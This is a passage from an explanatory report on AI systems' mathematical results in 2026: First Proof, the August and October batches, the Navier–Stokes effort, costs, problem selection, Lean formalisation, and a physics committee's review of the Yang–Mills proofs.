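The model also had human help in reaching this score, and it was still in training at the time. An OpenAI researcher recalled that it solved problems 9 and 10 first and at least three more as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy. They asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, passed text back and forth between it and ChatGPT, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. Scientific American notes that First Proof's rules forbade mathematical input from humans. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how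 anyone could judge how much of such a proof came from the AI.

A second round in June had tighter rules. Ten researchers again each supplied a question they had solved, and Nature reports that none had appeared in the literature or online. Only publicly available models could take part, which limited the entrants to ChatGPT‑5.5 Pro and three systems built by university groups. The organisers paid expert graders, who met at Harvard for two days. Scientific American compares those two days with the half a year or more that reviewing a typical proof takes.

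This second round came closer to a controlled experiment than anything OpenAI has published about its own batches, because outsiders could use the same kind of model and the people who chose the questions did not work for its maker. The October release is far larger and its problems are much harder, but it has neither feature.

### Two counterexamples in May and July

OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture on 20 May. Shein (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, reports that the model was general-purpose rather than built for mathematics, and that OpenAI said outside mathematicians had reviewed the result. Quanta Magazine calls the disproof the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

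Within weeks, human mathematicians had substantially improved the result, and others had used related techniques on different problems. OpenAI lists five follow-up papers, one of which disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Under that conjecture, a finite set of numbers can't have both few sums and few products. The numbers from 1 to 10, for instance, have only 19 different sums of two members but 42 different products, while the first ten powers of two have only 19 different products but 55 different sums. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi had conjectured that, for a large set of n numbers, at least one of the two counts must be close to $n^2$.

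The number of Erdős problems that OpenAI tried in May isn't known, and the evidence on cost is weak. AI Productivity's *GPT-Next Solves an 80-Year-Old Math Problem for Less Than $1,000* says only that the computing "reportedly" cost less than $1,000. That figure would be consistent with the costs of the later batches.

In July Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that if a map is given by polynomials and its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then polynomials can also undo the map. It covers complex coordinates and any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the determinant measures how much the map stretches areas near each point. For example, the map that sends the point (x, y) to $(x + y^2,\, y)$ has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and polynomials undo it by sending (u, v) back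 to $(u - v^2,\, v)$.

A counterexample to this conjecture is unusually easy to check. One calculates the determinant and shows that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Finding such a map took more than 80 years. Like the unit-distance disproof, the counterexample is a single success by someone who was free to choose the problem, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

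### The ten results of 1 August

OpenAI's next batch came from an internal version of Astra. The company said it selected problems that had been open, with no progress on the main result, for at least ten years and usually much longer. This rule describes the ten problems OpenAI published, but doesn't explain how the company chose which problems to attempt.

The ten results come from eight fields. Four of the fields are in pure mathematics: the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, groups, operator algebras and extremal combinatorics. The other four are closer to computer science: error-correcting codes, circuits that only do arithmetic, quantum complexity and the lattice problems behind some kinds of encryption. The results include the first proof that some groups are non-sofic, meaning that finite objects can't approximate them in a certain sense, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture.

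Ehrhart's volume conjecture is an example of the simpler statements. In the plane, it concerns convex shapes whose centre of mass has whole-number coordinates and whose interior contains no other point with whole-number coordinates. The largest area such a shape can have is 4.5, which the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) achieves. Astra solved the problem fully by finding the maximum volume in every dimension.

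Another result settles Erdős problem 183, which concerns groups of people in which every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours. If the group is large enough, some three people must be joined by lines of a single colour. The smallest size that guarantees this is six people for two colours and 17 for three, and the question was how fast it grows with k. Astra proved that it grows faster than $C^k$ for every constant C. A second combinatorial result settles two more Erdős problems, 146 and 180.

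At least three of the ten August results are improved bounds that leave the larger question open: one on the density of sphere packings, one on the size of error-correcting codes, and one on the work needed to compute a permanent. For permanents, Astra showed that an arithmetic formula must have size at least on the order of $n^4/\log n$. The VP ≠ VNP proofs of November give a bound that exceeds this one for large enough $n$. August's batch mixed full solutions with partial results, as October's did, but with only ten results a reader can tell which are which.

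Humans and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and Astra then translated every argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) describes a 249-page manuscript and ten Lean proofs with no gaps. OpenAI also published the model's narration of its thinking for each solution and took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

#### What the $2,000 paid for

OpenAI estimated that the tokens its model used in finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the rates it charged for GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That sum is for all ten results, or about $200 each on average, though Willison took it to be just under $2,000 for each. Astra's two successes in the Erdős benchmark that same month each cost only slightly more than $200, which makes the lower figure plausible.

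The $2,000 covers only finding the solutions, not writing the manuscripts or the Lean versions, or attempting the problems on which the model failed. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote in a post that the company had tried other major problems without success and hadn't spent much on each. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the post.

The only number for the attempts is hearsay from the blog Calegari writes as Persiflage. In *OpenAI, updated*, Persiflage (2026) repeats a source's message that the "word on the math streets of SF" was something like 500 problems. He says he doesn't know how much of an insider the source is, and that he may have been readier to believe the number because it was in the range he expected.

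If the rumour were true and failures cost as much as successes, the whole exercise would have cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per published result, which is 50 times the $200 average. A reader of Calegari's post mentioned another rumour that OpenAI had plenty of unreleased results. Calegari didn't know whether that was true, but thought it possible to generate a huge number of results good enough for a reasonable journal. The ten may therefore have been selected from a larger set of solutions, as the October families were.

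#### Other models on the same ten problems

Alpöge gave the ten problems to Claude Fable and had solutions to five within 24 hours. He reported using a generic prompt, no internet access and no human help during the work. Fable's argument was essentially the same as Astra's only for Ehrhart's conjecture. Others got both Fable and Sol to prove that non-sofic groups exist, according to a post that thezvi quotes. So models other than Astra could solve at least six of the ten problems.

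This weakens the case that the August results came from a large jump in ability. They came partly from the decision to try so many problems. But the later attempts had an advantage, because Alpöge already knew which ten problems a model could solve, while OpenAI had to find them among a larger number.

One of the ten problems concerns two players who can't talk but share entangled particles. If they can't win a certain game every time, their chance of winning many copies of it at once should fall exponentially with the number of copies. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a slower fall in a 2016 paper. In July, about a month before the announcement, he gave the remaining problem to GPT‑5.5, which didn't get far. Astra's proof continues from that paper. Alpöge's run with Fable also solved the problem, so GPT‑5.5's failure was weak evidence of what another model could do a few weeks later.

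### Navier–Stokes in September

OpenAI began its September effort with famous problems rather than a list of stuck ones. On 1 September it set its new internal model to work on all six open Millennium Prize Problems, a few other high-impact questions and some easier ones. One of the easier ones was the Euler problem, which concerns whether a frictionless fluid can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a version without an outside force in about 50 hours.

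OpenAI's staff then decided Navier–Stokes was the best target. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on in new prompts. They switched to a further trained version of the model when it became available. OpenAI says the successful group had received this kind of guidance and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

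The humans supplied no part of the proof, as far as OpenAI's account shows, but they made research decisions that the head of a laboratory might make. For a typical October result, humans made no comparable decisions after the model received its prompt.

The fact that only one of the six prize problems was solved is a poor guide to the difficulty of the other five, because OpenAI took agents off them partway through. The company's model produced a proof about one of those five, the Yang–Mills problem, on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

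Executives said the solution had cost "millions of dollars", Axios reports. The token counts are consistent with this. All the attempted problems together used about 300 billion output tokens, which Willison priced at $15 million at Astra's public rates. Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at the same rates. The internal model's actual costs are unknown.

The entire October release may well have used fewer tokens than Navier–Stokes alone. Leech and colleagues estimate at most about 20 million tokens per result, so the successful runs for 372 families would have used no more than 7.4 billion, less than 6% of the Navier–Stokes total. Even 4,000 runs of that length would have used 80 billion. These numbers are rough, and the October total could be higher if OpenAI ran problems repeatedly.

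### What had changed by October

The October release is much larger than the August batch, with 372 families of results compared with ten results about two months earlier. The range of subjects had already begun to widen by August. OpenAI found its May result while working through a selection of Erdős problems, but only two of the ten August results settled problems on that list. The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, including number theory and logic, which aren't on the August list of fields.

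OpenAI also dropped the ten-year rule, or at least did not apply it to everything it published. Google DeepMind had lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication in August 2026, weeks before the October release lowered it again. Markman's proof of the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties of dimension four and the proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture both date from 2025. Problems with progress this recent would have failed August's test. The change removed the only criterion that outsiders could check, but it didn't necessarily lower the standard, because some of these problems are more important than ones nobody had touched for a decade.

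OpenAI disclosed that it had posed 4,000 problems, the first time it had given an official total for one of its large batches, but it did not list them. For the August batch, readers had only Brown's admission of failures and Calegari's rumour.

All ten results in the August batch had Lean formalizations, compared with 42% of the manuscripts in October. The share fell because OpenAI stopped waiting for a formalization before it published a proof, but the number of formalized main results rose from ten to 300. All three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew a day after the October release contained an error that a complete Lean proof would have exposed.

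Both releases included ten reasoning summaries, one for every result in August but for fewer than 3% of the families in October. OpenAI's staff helped write the August manuscripts and vouched for them, while in October the company warned that results without a Lean version might have problems. At August's average of about 25 pages per result, 719 manuscripts would total about 18,000 pages, far more than the staff could have edited with the same care in the time available.

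The cost per success seems to have changed much less than the scale. August's average of $200 falls within the $100 to $1,000 that Leech and colleagues estimate for October. Comparing the two can't show whether solutions became cheaper, because the August figure uses an older model's prices and the October range is an outside guess. But they suggest that OpenAI got more results mainly by running a better model on more problems, rather than by spending far more on each one.

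### The batch of 26 October

Less than three weeks after the October release, OpenAI announced only three results and changed its procedure again. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to check and explain the results, and let them advise on what to publish. According to OpenAI, they recommended a different approach for each result. The dates in the table come from 张 (2026), *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, a Chinese news report.

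| Result | Proof in ordinary language | Lean version | Published on 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture | 18 October | 19 October | Both versions |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 16 October | 17 October | Both versions, with a team to explain them |
| Yang–Mills theory and quantum chromodynamics | 9 and 18 September | 16 October | Neither version |

The experts advised OpenAI to post the local smoothing proof directly, as on 6 October, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

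The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3SAT, the same problem about logical formulas that the Unique Games proof relies on. Trying every combination of values for n unknowns takes about $2^n$ steps. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis was that they all need at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta > 0$. OpenAI's model disproved this by proving that, however small $\delta$ is, some method needs fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ steps once n is large. With $\delta = 0.01$, for example, adding 100 unknowns only doubles the bound.

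This doesn't show that P equals NP, because the number of steps could still grow faster than every power of n. But hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems have no fast algorithms. Their theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" remain valid but no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard. OpenAI says faster practical algorithms will take much more research.

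Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane, agreed to lead the work of explaining the proof together with Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an open letter quoted by 张, the three wrote that their involvement did not certify the result, and that others had to be able to reconstruct and question it. Some of the October manuscripts would have benefited from the same arrangement, but it would be very difficult to find three leading specialists for each of 372 families.

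The release of 6 October did not include all of OpenAI's significant results. The company's model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists almost four weeks before the release, and the proof about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, was also ready by then, but OpenAI included neither.

A committee of five experts led by the Nobel laureate David Gross withheld the physics proofs while it checked them. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defend this decision in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement dated 25 November. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on.

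This example shows that a Lean proof can be valid without proving the announced theorem. All three results in the batch had Lean versions, so OpenAI had returned to August's standard for Lean coverage, but full coverage alone would not have caught this problem.

The committee now favours a short, fixed delay for results whose publication is left to a group like itself. It thinks physicists as a whole, not the reviewing group, should set this policy, and it will not hold anything back until they have discussed it. On 25 November it released all of OpenAI's remaining material on GitHub under its own name, labelling each item it had not yet assessed and noting the problems it already knew about.
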